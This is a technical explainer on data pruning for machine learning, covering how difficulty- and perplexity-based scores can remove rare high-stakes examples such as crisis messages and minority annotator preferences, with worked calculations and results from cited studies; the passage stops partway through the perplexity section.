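# How Data Pruning Treats Rare Safety-Critical Examples and Minority Preferences

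## What data pruning is and why rare examples are hard to judge

Data pruning means removing part of a training set before or during training, usually based on a score that developers compute for each example. They do it to save money, because a model trains faster on less data, and often to improve the model, because large datasets contain spam, duplicates and wrong labels. Developers use scores because nobody can read every example in a large dataset and decide whether the model needs it. If a dataset holds only a few hundred examples of a kind, one bad cutoff can remove nearly all of them, whereas a bad score does little damage to a common kind because plenty of similar examples survive.

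### Score, rank, cut, train

In most pruning, developers score every example, rank the examples by score, choose a cutoff (or a band of scores) that decides which ones to keep, and train on those. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a utility function, which maps each example to a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the number to decide whether to keep the example. The utility function can be very simple. One of the survey's illustrations checks only whether a text has more than ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Another estimates how likely the text is to be a Wikipedia article.

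The pruning score often comes from a model. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a reference model supplies the information for scoring, and the remaining examples are then used to train a separate main model. The reference model may be used off the shelf or first fine-tuned on the full dataset. Either way, its weaknesses can affect which examples the main model trains on.

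Developers prune data at several stages of building a language model. For pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, they use a series of filters to remove large parts of collections such as Common Crawl, which Albalak and colleagues put at around 250 billion web pages. Instruction data, which teaches a model to follow requests, can shrink even more. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025) cites a method called LESS that cut instruction datasets to 5% of their original size. Preference data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator marked as better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) separates offline pruning, which happens during preprocessing, from online pruning, which picks prompts during training, for instance by estimating how likely the model is to succeed at each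 one.

### Rare, high-stakes and minority-preference examples

A *rare example* belongs to a type that makes up a very small share of the dataset. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) gives a harmless case from SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. According to the label, if a man plays a keyboard, it follows that he plays the piano. The pair "keyboard" and "piano" occurs only twice in the paper's training data.

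A *high-stakes* or *safety-critical example* teaches behaviour in a situation where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a conversation with someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to make the chatbot better at recognising distress and guiding people towards help. These conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on that update. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) mentions more than one billion weekly users, and 0.07% of that would be some 700,000 people a week. Yet a training set sampled from ordinary traffic would contain only about one such message in 10,000.

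A *minority preference* is a judgment that a smaller group of annotators holds consistently and most annotators do not share. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to someone asking whether to take a job far from their ageing parents. Eighty prefer the answer that starts from the person's own ambitions. The other twenty prefer the one that starts from duty to the family, and they choose the same way on similar questions, which distinguishes them from people who clicked the wrong button.

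Rarity, high stakes and minority status are separate properties, though people easily confuse them. Rarity depends on the dataset, stakes depend on the world outside it, and minority status depends on who annotated the examples. A message from a suicidal caller is common in a crisis line's records but still serious. The keyboard example is rare, but it is neither high-stakes nor a minority preference. The question about moving away from one's parents is ordinary, and neither answer is dangerous. The properties sometimes coincide, as when a few annotators who know a dialect's slang recognise a threat that everyone else reads as a joke.

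Even a careful classification of rare knowledge can group high-stakes examples with low-stakes ones. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide rare knowledge into linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal kinds. The domain-specific kind includes both rare diseases and archaic craft techniques. For rare diseases, the paper cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of cases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

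Ordinary pruning scores don't measure stakes either, meaning how much harm a mistake would do. Du and colleagues identify three common objectives behind pruning methods: keeping difficult examples, keeping a diverse set, and keeping examples relevant to some validation data. Relevance comes closest to measuring stakes, because developers could fill the validation set with crisis conversations, but then the knowledge of stakes comes from the developers. A toxicity filter measures how offensive a text is, not how much harm a wrong reply to it would do. A method's stated objective is also a poor guide to which examples it will keep. Du and colleagues found that methods for selecting difficult examples sometimes preferred ones that the model already predicted correctly, far from its decision boundary, and that two such methods could select drastically different examples.

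### What an average hides

Suppose a dataset has 200,000 examples, of which 400, or 0.2%, are high-stakes. That is twenty times the share of psychosis and mania messages in ChatGPT's traffic. If pruning deletes all 400 and the model then fails every case of that kind, its average accuracy on a test set with the same mix falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, assuming it does as well as before on everything else. The drop is smaller if the model already got some of these cases wrong.

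In a test of 5,000 questions, that is ten answers. Retraining alone can change accuracy by as much. When Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained an image classifier 100 times on the same data, its accuracy varied by about 0.28 points around the mean. A benchmark average will hardly show the loss, and it will hardly show improvements on rare examples either. According to heise, the update raised the share of psychosis and mania conversations that GPT-5 handled as OpenAI wanted from 27% to 92%. At 0.01% of messages, that 65-point gain raises the average over all messages by less than a hundredth of a point. Ordinary categories can be affected too, since pruning by some difficulty scores badly reduces accuracy on a few classes without lowering the average much.

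A more direct check is to count which examples survived. The *retention rate* is the share of a set of examples that survives pruning. If a run keeps 120,000 of the 200,000 examples, the dataset's retention rate is 60%. If it keeps 120 of the 400 high-stakes examples, theirs is 30%. The *retention ratio* divides a group's retention rate by that of the whole dataset:

$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{120/400}{120{,}000/200{,}000} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.5$$

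A ratio below 1 means that pruning removed a larger share of the group than of the dataset as a whole, and here the high-stakes examples survived at half the general rate. A report should give the survival rate alongside the ratio, because a run that keeps 5% of everything, including the high-stakes examples, has a ratio of 1 but leaves only 20 of the 400 high-stakes examples. With counts that small, chance can change the ratio substantially, so the report should also include a confidence interval.

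It can be hard to know which 400 examples to count. OpenAI describes signs of risk in conversations as subtle, spread across messages, or "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

### Why a single rare example may be worth keeping

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a score based on the dataset alone, however good, can recognise the rare examples that matter. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tries to explain why neural networks fit even the strangest items in their training data. His long-tail theory treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, so a dataset will contain only one example from some of them. Feldman calls these examples singletons.

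He assumes that the learner often cannot work out a singleton's label from the rest of the data. It then has to memorise the label, which Feldman defines by comparing two training runs:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it saw that example.

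How much a model gains from memorising an example depends on how often the example's subpopulation will appear again. If the subpopulation's frequency is about 1/*n*, about one future case in *n* will belong to it, and learning the single label is likely to improve the model's accuracy on all those cases. The gain is on the order of 1/*n* per example, which adds up over thousands of such examples. An extreme outlier might have a frequency of 1/*n*², so the model will almost never encounter a similar case and gains almost nothing from memorising it.

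Rare examples are hard to judge because those worth memorising and those not worth memorising can each appear only once in a sample. Feldman illustrates this with a mixture of *n*/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/*n* and *n*²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/*n*², with two equally likely labels. When *n* is 10,000, half of all data comes from 5,000 moderately rare subpopulations and half from 50 million extremely rare ones. A sample of 10,000 contains about 1,840 singletons from the moderately rare group, whose subpopulations make up 18.4% of future data. Guessing the labels for that 18.4% would lower accuracy by about 9 points. The sample also contains about 5,000 singletons from the extremely rare group, whose subpopulations make up only 0.005% of future data. A learner that knew the true frequencies would memorise only the 1,840 moderately rare singletons. With only the sample, it cannot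 tell the two groups apart, so it does best to memorise all 6,840.

In Feldman's main theorem, each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that showed up exactly once. For a Zipf distribution, where the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n* and about 17% of the examples are singletons. In a ten-class problem, a learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 points above the best achievable error, which is itself about 15%. If no subpopulation has a frequency anywhere near 1/*n*, the cost all but vanishes.

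Wrong labels make the sorting even harder. When a mislabelled example has many neighbours of the same kind, their labels reveal the mistake, but a singleton has no such neighbours. The learner's best strategy is to memorise a singleton's label as long as that label is more likely than any other to be correct, so it will sometimes memorise an error. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) state in *SoK*, a review of work on memorisation, that mislabelled samples and useful representatives of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable at training time.

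Feldman wrote about learners, but the argument extends to pruning because a model cannot memorise a deleted example. A score computed from the same dataset has the same ambiguity. Developers who drop the oddest examples to remove errors also lose useful rare cases, and those who keep them keep the errors too. Outside information can resolve the ambiguity. For example, an expert can read a strange crisis conversation and say whether its label is right.

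Feldman's accounting also treats every mistake as equally bad, and by that measure the extreme outlier is worthless. If some mistakes do more harm than others, an example's value depends on its frequency times the harm of getting it wrong, and that harm can't be determined from the data. A case of frequency 1/*n*² whose failure does as much damage as *n* ordinary errors is then worth as much as an ordinary case of frequency 1/*n*.

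### What happened when researchers removed memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on images in 2020. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. They used this method because leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So the memorised examples contributed more to accuracy than average, although on inspection they were a mixture of unusual pictures, outliers and labelling errors.

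The 0.8-point gap is small, but Feldman and Zhang found a larger effect on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset. They looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected accuracy on one test image, and found 1,015 pairs covering 888 test images. Training without the memorised images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. The drop was concentrated there partly because Feldman and Zhang chose those test images for their sensitivity. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and these mostly joined similar-looking images from different series.

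Zheng and Jiang found the same pattern in text, on a smaller scale. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, removing the 30% of training examples with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising also helps models beyond close matches, by letting them handle new combinations of rare data and features. These experiments support the claim that deleting unusual examples hurts accuracy on similar unusual cases, but none measured how serious the resulting errors would be, so extending the claim to crisis conversations is an inference.

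Keeping a rare example does not guarantee that a model learns from it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed two artificial tasks into the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They varied the tasks' frequency from about 1,000 instances per batch to one instance every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the infrequent tasks. In the small models, updates from common text overwrote what the model had learned before the next rare instance arrived. Pruning can help if it spares the rare examples. Cutting the 200,000 examples to 100,000 while keeping all 400 high-stakes ones doubles their share to 0.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model, though their tasks were three-token puzzles, and real conversations are much more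 complex.

Which examples a pruning criterion removes is a separate question from whether the trained model gets worse on those cases. The first question can be answered from retention rates, without any training. Answering the second requires a model trained on the pruned data, a comparison model trained on the full data or on a random subset of equal size, and a test set with enough of the relevant cases to show a difference.

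## Pruning by error, uncertainty and entropy

A difficulty score measures how hard an example is for a model. Developers train a model on the full dataset, often only briefly, record its error or uncertainty on every example, and then usually delete the easy ones. This should favour rare examples, because models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But mislabelled examples are also hard for models, so developers often delete the hardest examples too, which can remove rare ones.

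### Five difficulty scores

These scores come from research on classification, where a model assigns a probability to each possible label. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed EL2N, short for error L2-norm. It is the distance between the model's prediction and the label:

$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the list of predicted probabilities, *y* is a list with 1 for the given label and 0 for every other, and 𝔼 is an average over training runs. The score is 0 when the model puts all its probability on the given label and √2 when it puts it all on one other label. Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for a few epochs (passes through the data), averaged their scores and kept the highest-scoring examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, they could delete half the data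 this way without losing accuracy.

Their other score, GraNd, is the size of the gradient that an example produces:

$$\text{GraNd}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(p(x), y) \rVert_2$$

where ℓ is the loss and *w* the model's weights. It measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights in one training step. Paul and colleagues prove that leaving an example out of a step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times this norm. An example with a tiny gradient therefore can't contribute much at that step. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large gradient may cancel against others and achieve nothing.

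In a single-layer model, GraNd equals EL2N multiplied by the length of the input vector. Before training, the predictions carry almost no information, so GraNd mostly reflects input length. Consistent with this, Kirsch found in a 2023 replication, *Does ‘Deep Learning on a Data Diet’ Reproduce?*, that GraNd computed before training correlates strongly with input length and does no better than random pruning on CIFAR-10. The original paper had reported good results in this setting because of a software bug, which has since been corrected.

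Forgetting counts need a full training run. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) check each example whenever it comes up in training and record a forgetting event if the model used to classify it correctly but now gets it wrong. Developers keep the examples with the most forgetting events. Examples that the model never gets right have no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues rank them as if they had been forgotten infinitely often. In five runs on CIFAR-10, the networks learned and never forgot 31.3% of the images.

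Dynamic Uncertainty, from He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, measures how much the probability of the given label moves around during training. For a window of *J* epochs starting at epoch *k*, it takes the standard deviation

$$U_k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\left(p_{k+j} - \bar{p}_k\right)^2}{J-1}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the given label in each epoch and *p̄* its mean over the window. He and colleagues use windows of ten epochs, slide them through the whole run, average the results and keep the highest-scoring examples.

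Predictive entropy is the spread of the model's probabilities over all labels:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

*Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019) computes the entropy of a trained model's predictions and keeps the examples with the highest values. To reduce computation, it uses a small, fast model to score examples for a large one, and reports that the two rank examples similarly. Unlike the other scores, entropy doesn't use the example's own label.

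### Three examples scored by hand

Suppose a classifier sorts messages to a helpline into "urgent" and "not urgent". Three invented messages are in its training data:

- *The pharmacy question*: "What time does the pharmacy close?", with the label "not urgent". It is common and easy.
- *The farewell message*: "I've found a home for the cat and paid everyone back", with the label "urgent". The writer is suicidal. The message is rare, high-stakes and correctly labelled.
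- *The sofa message*: "I've sold the sofa and cleared out the garage", with the label "urgent". The writer is moving house, and an annotator clicked the wrong button.

The table shows one invented training run of five epochs. EL2N comes from the model after epoch 2, entropy (with natural logarithms) comes from the model after epoch 5, and Dynamic Uncertainty uses windows of three epochs to keep the arithmetic short.

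| Message | Probability of the given label, epochs 1–5 | EL2N | Forgetting events | Dynamic Uncertainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pharmacy | 0.80, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Farewell | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.40 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Sofa | 0.04, 0.08, 0.25, 0.52, 0.35 | 1.30 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

After epoch 2, the prediction for the farewell message misses the label by 0.90 on each of the two classes, so the norm of the error is √(0.90² + 0.90²) = 1.27. The model gets the message right in epoch 4 and wrong in epoch 5, which counts as one forgetting event. The standard deviations in the three windows are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.18, and they average 0.16. The entropy is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.67.

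All four scores separate the pharmacy question from the farewell and sofa messages, but they don't separate those two from each other. Real mislabelled examples won't always resemble rare ones this closely, but a developer can't tell from the scores when they do.

The scores disagree if the model never learns the farewell message. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 in every epoch. EL2N is then 1.40, almost the maximum, and the forgetting count is infinite, so developers who keep high-scoring examples will keep the message. But Dynamic Uncertainty is 0 because the probability never changes, and entropy is 0.06, the same as for the pharmacy question, because the model is just as confident even though it is wrong. Pruning low-scoring examples by either of these two measures deletes the message. This is more likely with a small scoring model if, as Huang and colleagues'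 experiments suggest, small models learn rare material less well.

A minority preference can also look like a labelling error. For example, the annotators split 80 to 20 on the question about moving away from one's parents. A model that has learned these proportions gives the minority's choice a probability of 0.2. A comparison with a minority label then has an EL2N of 1.13, against 0.28 for one with a majority label. Keeping the hardest examples would favour the minority's labels, and keeping the easiest would remove them. The entropy is 0.50 for both. These figures are calculated from the formulas, and none of the experiments in this section tested the effect on real annotators.

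### Keeping the hardest, the easiest or the middle

Once developers have ranked the examples, they must choose which to keep. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied when to keep the hardest ones by analysing a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, that learns from labels supplied by another perceptron. They used a briefly trained model to measure each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and counted examples with small margins as hard. Keeping the hardest examples beat random pruning when there were many examples per parameter, but did worse than random when there were few, and keeping the easiest was then better. Hard examples refine the boundary, which helps little until the model has learned its rough position from easy ones. The same switch appeared when they trained a neural network on versions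 of CIFAR-10 pruned using EL2N.

This advice can work against rare kinds of data, because a large dataset can contain a small one. A set of 200,000 conversations may be big enough to justify keeping the hardest. But if only 400 of them involve a crisis, the model has few examples of crises to learn from, and by the same reasoning it most needs the typical ones. A rule that keeps the hardest examples overall would delete those typical crisis conversations before the unusual ones. Sorscher and colleagues did not test this, but an experiment on small groups of images, described later in this section, suggests the same problem.

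The usual reason for pruning the hardest examples is that they may be mislabelled. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the most forgotten images were the ones with wrong labels, and every mislabelled image was forgotten. But even with the original labels, the most forgotten images included some with unusual features.

To find the best range of scores to keep, Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on 40% of the data at a time, moving this window from the easiest images to the hardest. Accuracy rose until the window included the very hardest images. The best window left out about 500 of these, or 1% of the dataset, and it left out more when the researchers randomised 10% of the labels. The excluded images can be mislabelled, but they can also be unrepresentative of their class or taken from odd angles.

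Trimming even 1% of a dataset of 200,000 removes 2,000 examples, five times the number of crisis conversations in the example above. Paul and colleagues advise caution about dropping high-scoring examples without a validation set, and they cite Feldman's argument about singletons. A validation set drawn from ordinary traffic would contain too few crisis conversations to help much here.

Dynamic Uncertainty keeps the examples on which the model's predictions fluctuate during training. When He and colleagues deleted a quarter of ImageNet by each method, Dynamic Uncertainty removed many easy images and many that the model persistently got wrong. Forgetting removed more of the easy images and fewer of the hard ones, and EL2N removed only easy ones. Entropy removed many of the uncertain images because it uses only the final prediction. The paper's examples of hard images removed by Dynamic Uncertainty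 look mislabelled, such as a cowboy boot labelled "buckle". Average accuracy after pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty was 79.54%, compared with 79.58% on the full dataset.

More recent work tracks how the loss changes during training to tell hard examples from mislabelled ones. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the change in an example's loss over recent epochs with the change in average loss on a small set of trusted examples. If the two fall together, the label is probably right. Qin and colleagues added this comparison to InfoBatch, which reselects examples during training, and tested it on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real annotation errors. With about 30% of the data pruned, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.4%. However, the trusted average mostly reflects common cases, so a rare example that the model learns late could still look like an error. Qin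 and colleagues argue that the loss changes differently for hard, correctly labelled examples than for mislabelled ones, but the gain they report is in overall accuracy.

### Classes that disappear

Most of these methods were tuned for average accuracy. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) examined how they affect the classes where a model is weakest. The paper compared EL2N, GraNd, forgetting, Dynamic Uncertainty, random pruning and CoreSet, which picks images to cover the dataset. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, with three runs per setting. They measured average accuracy and worst-class accuracy, which is accuracy on the class where the model does worst.

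Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst classes. Keeping 10% of CIFAR-100 leaves 5,000 images, or 50 per class if the cut is even, but Dynamic Uncertainty left some classes with none. It removed the most images from the classes on which a model trained on the full data already did poorly. Judging by the formula, this may be because when the model never learns many of a class's images, their probabilities stay low and steady, which keeps their scores low.

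As with the crisis conversations, such a loss barely changes the average. If the model used to score 40% on five of 100 classes, those five contributed only 2 points to the average.

Every class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, so the classes that vanished were hard but not rare. Pruning can therefore remove a whole class because of its difficulty alone. A class that is both hard and rare has fewer examples to lose, though this benchmark didn't measure that combination at such low retention.

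Forgetting, by contrast, cut easy classes more than any other method did. At low retention rates, it also left the classes more equal in size than EL2N or GraNd did. The table shows average accuracy, then worst-class accuracy (both in per cent), for the three methods that Vysogorets and colleagues report in most detail.

| Dataset | Share kept | Random | GraNd | Forgetting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
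| CIFAR-100 (full data: 70.0 / 35.8) | 80% | 68.2 / 33.0 | 69.3 / 39.0 | 69.4 / 33.3 |
| | 50% | 64.8 / 30.1 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 65.2 / 34.0 |
| | 30% | 59.1 / 24.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| TinyImageNet (full data: 61.6 / 17.8) | 80% | 59.7 / 17.3 | 60.0 / 15.8 | 60.2 / 15.2 |
| | 50% | 53.6 / 10.0 | 48.7 / 12.4 | 48.1 / 9.5 |
| | 30% | 47.8 / 8.7 | 30.4 / 1.0 | 25.9 / 1.0 |

Small differences in the worst-class figures don't mean much. Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of the test images for validation, which leaves about 50 per class in CIFAR-100, so each image counts for 2 percentage points. GraNd's improvement from 35.8% to 39.0% amounts to fewer than two images per run. Its fall to 12.3% when 30% of the data remains is much too large to dismiss this way.

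Favouring hard classes wasn't enough to protect them, either. On TinyImageNet at 30%, forgetting had a worst-class accuracy of 1.0%, against 8.7% for random pruning. Part of the problem is which images survive within a class. When Vysogorets and colleagues kept the class proportions that GraNd and forgetting had produced but drew the images within each class at random, worst-class accuracy often improved. Their remedy, quotas based on each class's error rate, also works best with random selection within the class. A group can therefore keep a good share of its examples and still lose the ordinary ones from which a model would learn it.

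### Milder results from lighter pruning

Sorscher and colleagues found more reassuring results for individual classes when they compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with networks trained on the 80% left after pruning by EL2N, memorisation score, or distance from typical images. Across the 1,000 classes, accuracy stayed close to that of the full-data model. The classes that were already weakest lost slightly more accuracy than the others, but the effect was very small.

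That check used light pruning, and the paper's main ImageNet experiments also had a safeguard. Sorscher and colleagues had found that every score they tried, unlike random pruning, made class sizes more unequal, whether they kept the hard images or the easy ones. Scores differ so much between classes that a single cutoff can remove most of one class and little of another. They therefore guaranteed each class at least half of the images it would have had under an even cut. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, so with 80% kept, an even cut leaves 1,024 and the guarantee is 512. Without the safeguard, their pruned models did worse. The safeguard depends on class labels, so an unlabelled kind of example, such as veiled suicidal messages inside a general "health" category, gets no guarantee.

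Light pruning may even help weak classes. Pote and colleagues (2023), as cited by Vysogorets and colleagues, found that models trained on the 80–90% of the data kept by EL2N pruning were more accurate on underperforming classes than models trained on the full dataset. GraNd's 39.0% on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this, but its 15.8% on TinyImageNet is not.

The pruning rate explains much of the disagreement. A light cut by EL2N or GraNd removes mainly easy images, which come disproportionately from strong classes, so weak classes make up more of what is left. A heavy cut leaves mostly atypical images, so even the weak classes lack typical members. Paul and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for a sharp drop in accuracy at extreme pruning levels, namely that the cut had excluded an entire large subpopulation. The pruning method explains the rest of the disagreement, since Dynamic Uncertainty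 removes persistently hard images along with the easy ones and so puts weak classes at risk directly.

It is less clear whether keeping high-EL2N examples preserves those a model can only memorise, which Feldman and Zhang showed to matter. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between EL2N and memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, while Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet. A developer therefore can't assume that EL2N is a good proxy for memorisation on a new dataset.

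### Rare examples that break a spurious pattern

Classes are a crude test, because the examples at risk often form a small group inside a class. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied such groups in ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can do well by relying on the background but fail on the exceptions. The smallest of the four combinations of bird type and background has 56 training images, about 1.2% of the total. These groups are minorities in the data and don't reflect disagreement among annotators.

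Dharmasiri and colleagues first tested whether difficulty scores rank the exceptions highly. They used average precision, which is high when the exceptions are near the top of a ranking and equals their share of the data when the ranking is random. EL2N and entropy were clearly better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison. Forgetting was less consistent. Its average precision was 23.9% on Waterbirds, against 4.7% for a random ranking, but on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors and outdoors, it was only 35.9%, against 30.4% for a random ranking.

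Keeping the hardest examples therefore weakened the spurious pattern. The paper measures the pattern's strength as the largest value of P(*a* | *y*)/P(*a*), where *y* is a class and *a* a misleading feature, so 1 means no association. In a dataset of city and country cars that appear with telltale objects, the value was 1.92 for a random 10% of the data, 1.54 for the hardest 10% by EL2N, and 2.0 for the easiest 10%.

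It did not reliably make the trained model better on the exceptions. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for five of the datasets, with the hardest and easiest examples chosen by EL2N. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes first every time. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and MultiNLI contains sentence pairs whose logical relation it must identify.

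| Dataset | 40% kept: random | 40%: hardest | 40%: easiest | 10% kept: random | 10%: hardest | 10%: easiest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 40.5 | 68.5 | 29.1 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 41.7 | 70.2 |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 34.8 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 58.4 | 7.7 | 45.6 |

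Across all ten datasets, keeping the hardest 40% of examples beat keeping a random 40% on six, tied on one and lost on three. When only 5% was kept, the hardest examples did better on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on seven. On Waterbirds, the hardest examples gave 68.5% at a retention rate of 10% but only 31.9% at 5%, where random pruning gave 44.7%. Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping the hardest examples as long as enough data remains for them to match a random subset, but that amount varied widely between their datasets.

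To see why keeping the exceptions wasn't enough, they used group labels, which a developer normally lacks. They fixed the number of images from each group and varied only which ones they chose. On Waterbirds and the city-and-country cars, choosing the hardest images within each group worked no better than choosing at random, and often worse. So with the same number of rare examples, a model can do worse if those examples are the hardest in their group. This supports the worry about the 400 crisis conversations, at least for images. Discarding the hardest 3% of all images before selecting helped where very small subsets had failed badly, but it also let some of the spurious pattern back in.

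### How far this carries over to text

Nearly all of this evidence, including the 2026 work by Qin and colleagues, comes from image classification. The closest evidence about language comes from the two text datasets in Dharmasiri and colleagues' study, where keeping the hardest examples worked worst. On CivilComments, the model trained on the hardest 10% had an average accuracy of 10.0%, compared with 85.3% for a random 10%. On MultiNLI, the figures were 19.5% and 73.6%.

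Those results are far below guessing, which would give about 50% with two classes and 33% with three. A model that is wrong 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question has learned nearly the reverse of the right rule. This is probably because the highest EL2N scores go to comments whose labels contradict the scoring model's predictions, so a new model trained on little else learns to contradict those predictions too. Some of those labels will be wrong and others will be correct labels on unusual comments, but training on them together makes the model misclassify ordinary comments. Keeping the hardest 60% of MultiNLI raised worst-group accuracy to 65.3%, compared with 58.0% for random pruning, though average accuracy fell from 80.1% to 73.9%. On CivilComments, keeping the hardest 60% still hurt the worst group, whose accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 72.4% for random pruning.

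Both datasets also have one correct label for each text, which EL2N and forgetting counts rely on. A written reply to someone in distress has no single correct version to compare against.

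## Pruning by perplexity

Most text used to train language models has no labels, so developers can't score it with EL2N or forgetting counts in their usual form. They can still measure how well a language model predicts each text, usually with perplexity, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that come next.

### Scoring two short texts

A language model reads from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. To compute perplexity, developers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that did come next, then undo the logarithm:

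$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{j=1}^{|z|}\ln P(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

Here *t*ⱼ is the *j*-th token of the text *z*, and |*z*| is the number of tokens. Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a mean of 0.05 gives a perplexity of 20, and a mean of 0.02 gives 50.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two invented factory notes, with each word counted as one token. For "Call back after lunch", the probabilities are 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.05. Their product is 0.05⁴, so the perplexity is 20. For "Valve stuck crew dizzy", they are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, which gives a product of 0.02⁴ and a perplexity of 50. Deleting every text with a perplexity above 40 would keep the lunch note and lose the report of a possible gas leak, while keeping only the texts above 40 would do the reverse.

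Rare words also raise the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. In a 20-token message where every token has a probability of 0.05, replacing two tokens with ones of probability 0.00001 raises the perplexity from 20 to 47. In a 512-token document, the same replacement raises it only to 21. A filter that removes high-perplexity text is therefore much more likely to remove a short message with a little slang or one drug name than a long article with the same words.

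### Which band to keep

The reference model can be an existing one or a small one trained on part of the dataset. Developers score the remaining texts with it, then keep those in a low, middle or high band of perplexity. If they keep half the data, the middle band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

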